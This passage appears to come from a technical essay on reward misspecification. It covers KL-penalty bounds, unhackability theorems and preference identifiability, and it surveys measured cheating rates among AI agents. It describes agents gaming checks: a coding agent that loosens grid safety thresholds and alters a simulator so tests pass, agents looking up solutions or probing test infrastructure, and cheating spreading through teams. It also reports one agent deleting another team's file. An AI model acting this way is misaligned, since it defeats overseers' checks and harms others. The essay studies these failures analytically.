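With 200 labels and the rarer C, both candidates remain plausible, even though their values for a policy that always answers C differ by the full range of the reward. Even a sample of 1,609 labels has a 20% chance of containing no C, and developers would learn nothing about C from such a sample. They should judge the candidates by the labels they actually have, so it would be a mistake to discard the second one merely because the detection error was 10% before the labels were collected.

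Human comparisons could also separate the candidates. Under the logistic preference model, labellers who can recognise the falsehood would prefer C to B 35% of the time if C is worth 0, and 60% of the time if it is worth 1.0. About 26 comparisons between the two answers would reduce the detection error to 10%. If the assistant gives C only 0.1% of the time and developers compare random pairs of its answers, they would need about 13,000 pairs, because only one in 500 pairs C with a different answer. If labellers share the proxy's mistake, they prefer C 60% of the time under both candidates, and the detection error returns to 50%.

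A bound of this kind for rewards would need a set of candidate true rewards, a model of how people's labels depend on each one, and enough data on the answers that optimisation might favour. The radius would be the largest distance from the proxy at which someone using the data would still mistake a candidate for the proxy as often as the chosen error level allows. Developers would have to recalculate it for each new policy, because the worst candidate depends on which answers the policy gives.

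The set of candidates might also leave out the true reward. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent address the corresponding problem in economics with two penalties. One covers uncertainty about how much weight to give each model in a set, and the other covers the possibility that the models themselves are wrong. In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (2020), they study an investor who suspects that every model under consideration is misspecified.

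For a reward model built from known features, the first penalty would cover uncertainty about their weights, and the second would cover missing features. Only the second could have protected the assistant whose reward model counted paragraphs. In Hansen and Sargent's framework, the user chooses the size of this second penalty.

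## Why measured reward error can miss what optimisation finds

Developers measure reward error on behaviour that the reference policy already produces. Optimisation then moves the policy towards behaviour that the proxy scores highly, including the behaviour it overrates most. An error estimate that is accurate for the sampled behaviour can therefore be badly wrong for the trained policy. In the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, training on the proxy alone usually led to states and actions that had high proxy reward and low true reward, and that almost never occurred under the reference policy.

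### Small average errors and large losses

If the assistant gives the false answer C one time in a thousand, the proxy's average error on the assistant's answers is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises the proxy loses the 0.6 it could have earned from B. If the assistant gave C one time in a million, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the loss would be the same.

An answer that the reference model gives with probability *p* adds only *p* times its error to the average error. So if the average error is ε, a single answer can be wrong by as much as ε/*p*. To guarantee that a maximiser loses at most *L*, developers would need an average error below *L* times the probability of the rarest answer. Even if the model gives each token a 50% chance, a particular 200-token answer has a probability of about 10^−60, and no realistic sample could establish an average error that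 small.

Limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy makes the requirement easier to meet. If proxy scores run from 0 to 1, the ideal KL-penalised policy makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Its true return can then fall below the reference policy's by at most (e^(1/β) + 1) × ε, where ε is the average error. The table shows the average error that keeps this loss below 0.1, and how many labelled answers, all showing no error, it would take to establish that the average error is that low with 95% confidence.

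| KL coefficient, β | Largest increase in any answer's probability | Average error allowed | Error-free labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 0.012 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 0.00067 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 0.0000045 | 660,000 |
| 0.05 | 490 million times | 0.0000000002 | 15 billion |

A low measured error is therefore useful evidence under a strong penalty but almost none under a weak one. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the error falls on the highest-scoring answers. The assistant that rarely answers C still gained true reward at a β of 0.1, where its average error of 0.001 was far too large for the guarantee. But developers can't tell from the average where the errors lie, just as they can't tell from a pool of 32 answers what happens at a much larger N.

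Quantilisation and Conformal Policy Control directly limit the increase in probability, so the allowed error shrinks in proportion to the limit rather than exponentially. A low measured error can also justify a lighter penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' method, because they expect a learned reward that is accurate on the reference policy's behaviour to correlate with the true reward there.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

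A proxy would avoid these problems if raising its expected return could never lower the expected true return. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, two rewards that are not equivalent can meet this condition only if one of them is constant.

The condition is strict because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. If C were a good answer with a true reward of 0.9 and the proxy still scored it at 1.0, the proxy would rank all three answers correctly. But switching from always answering B to answering A 64% of the time and C 36% of the time would raise the proxy return from 0.600 to 0.616 and lower the true return from 0.600 to 0.580. Unless the proxy and true rewards are equivalent, some shift of probability like this one raises the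 proxy return and lowers the true return.

If the policy must give the same answer every time, this proxy is unhackable, because there are only three possible policies and the proxy ranks them correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist when the set of policies is finite. They also show that leaving terms out of a reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes, usually leaves it hackable, although both seem like cautious simplifications.

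A hackable proxy is not necessarily dangerous. In the example, a policy that fully maximises the proxy always answers C, which is the best answer. Laidlaw and colleagues use a less demanding definition, under which a proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The unhackability theorem rules out a proxy that is safe at every stage of training, but it does not estimate how much damage hacking would do.

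### Very capable agents

Marklund and colleagues ask when the damage would be catastrophic. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could patch this fault in the reward once they knew about it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

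Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. An untrained policy achieves little but does no great harm, because serious harm takes skill. A very capable agent with an unrelated objective does much worse, because it rearranges the world to serve that objective. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. Samples from a weak reference policy would contain no catastrophic outcomes, so the reward error measured on those samples could be close to zero.

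The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ KL divergence between threshold and baseline ÷ attainability.

The KL divergence here compares two coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the other with a probability equal to the average true reward from optimising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. Dividing by attainability reflects the designer's need to identify many acceptable outcomes, since most of them will turn out to be unreachable.

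With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which takes at least 2.3 million comparisons because a comparison label carries at most one bit. If attainability is one in a billion, it takes at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger totals for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of how rare acceptable outcomes are, so it reaches terabytes only if the baseline is extraordinarily close to zero. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. Aouad and colleagues make a similar assumption when they cap the gain that a set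 of comparisons can support. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would stay just as large, but their argument applies to predictable environments where all the outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all.

They constrain such an agent with a KL penalty. If some untrained policies can turn out better than others, then however little information the designer supplies, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than the best untrained policy. The theorem establishes that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the designer's proxy is one.

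### Preferences and mistakes

Estimates based on human labels have another problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Behaviour depends on both a person's preferences and how they turn those preferences into choices, so the same behaviour can fit almost any set of preferences under a different assumption about how the person chooses.

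Suppose labellers prefer the false answer C to answer B 73% of the time. If they value fluency more than accuracy, C's high proxy score is correct, but if they value accuracy and didn't notice the falsehood, it is badly wrong. Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels of this kind doesn't show which is true.

In the logistic preference model, labellers choose C with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*g*/*s*)), where *g* is the reward gap and *s* is the labellers' noise level. A rate of 73% determines only that *g*/*s* is 1. The gap could be 1 with a noise level of 1, or 0.1 with a noise level of 0.1. It could even be −1 with a noise level of −1, which describes people who consistently pick the answer they like less. Earlier calculations avoided this ambiguity by assuming that people's noise level is 1.

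Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to tell a person's preferences from their mistakes, as the paper's title indicates. "People always do exactly what they want" is about as simple as an explanation can be, but it counts every mistake as a preference.

The problem is less severe in practice because even weak assumptions about rationality rule out the strangest explanations. If people who know the relevant facts choose the better answer more than half the time, the noise level can't be negative. Developers could then show labellers a fact-check and ask again. If support for C fell from 73% to 20%, the first labels probably reflected a mistake. The new labels would show which answer is better, but not by how much.

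Comparing labels from several sources can also bound the error. If ordinary labellers and professional fact-checkers disagree about which answer is better in 20% of pairs, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. The total could be higher, since both groups could be wrong about the same pairs. If developers also assume that the fact-checkers are wrong about at most 5% of pairs, the ordinary labellers can be wrong about at most 25%. This bound still depends on an assumption about people, but that assumption is much easier to defend than a direct guess at a reward model's error.

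### Flaws in the yardstick

Using a gold reward model avoids human judgement, but policies can exploit gold models too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack their gold model with enough optimisation, so they did not train any language model directly on it. In the other four environments, they did train on the true reward.

This means that a gold score is reliable only over some range of behaviour. A developer who uses a gold model to choose a KL budget assumes that the range extends at least as far as the budget. This limit doesn't invalidate results obtained with a gold model, since the policies in those experiments optimised a different reward.

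Inspecting the behaviour directly can also be an unreliable way to detect reward hacking, whether the inspector is a human or a language model (Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). Meta's HackBench tests how well models can search the logs of AI research agents for the exact commands used to cheat. The logs contain 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat (杨, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*). The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. One other model scored 61.47, and the rest scored below 53.

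Efroni's benchmark builds shortcuts into ordinary coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The resulting count of shortcut use is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent might also find one that nobody planted.

### How often current agents cheat

Cheating by AI agents is the most direct public evidence of misspecification in current systems. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte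 file that another team was still using.

Other tests give quite different figures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, for example by looking up published solutions. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the benchmark Cybench. The two figures have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable, but a developer who had taken 0.3% as a general limit would have been far too optimistic.

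These rates can also be too low because detectors miss cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the results lower-bound estimates for this reason. If a detector caught half of all cheating runs and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.8% would mean an actual rate of 1.6%.

### From a cheating rate to a bound

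A cheating rate resembles the average cost *c* in quantilisation, but it doesn't measure how much harm each incident does. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents. The site's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* classes 40.7% of them as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If the same share of each model's cheating were severe, such harm would occur in about one run in 3,700 for GPT-6.2 Astra and one in 47 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures only illustrate the calculation, because people are more likely to post about memorable incidents and only 6% of the reports concern reward hacking.

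A bound would also need to allow for chance. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so a cautious developer would use 7.8% as the bound. Even that figure applies only to tasks like those in the test.

The conditions under which an error rate is measured can matter more than its sampling error. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models working in teams. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a later problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A rate measured on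 agents working alone would therefore be a poor bound for a team.

Further training can also change the rate of cheating. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 50% of runs for a reward of 0.5, cheats in 0.8% of runs for a reward of 1.0, and otherwise fails and earns nothing. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward cheats in about 70% of runs, though its KL divergence from the original agent is only 3 nats. If cheating and honest work earned the same reward, the policy would cheat in only 1.6% of runs. The rate of cheating before training is the same in both cases, so developers also need to know how much the reward favours cheating.

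Attempts to suppress cheating can also change its form. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, so a developer who counted only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

Finally, a cheating rate measures an agent's behaviour, and the reward can be worse than that behaviour suggests. An agent might complete every task honestly, and so have a cheating rate of zero, even though the check would accept an obvious fake. A developer who then trained the agent against that check without a limit would have no protection. To use the rate in a method such as Conformal Policy Control, developers would have to measure it on their own reference policy, whose risk they must already accept.
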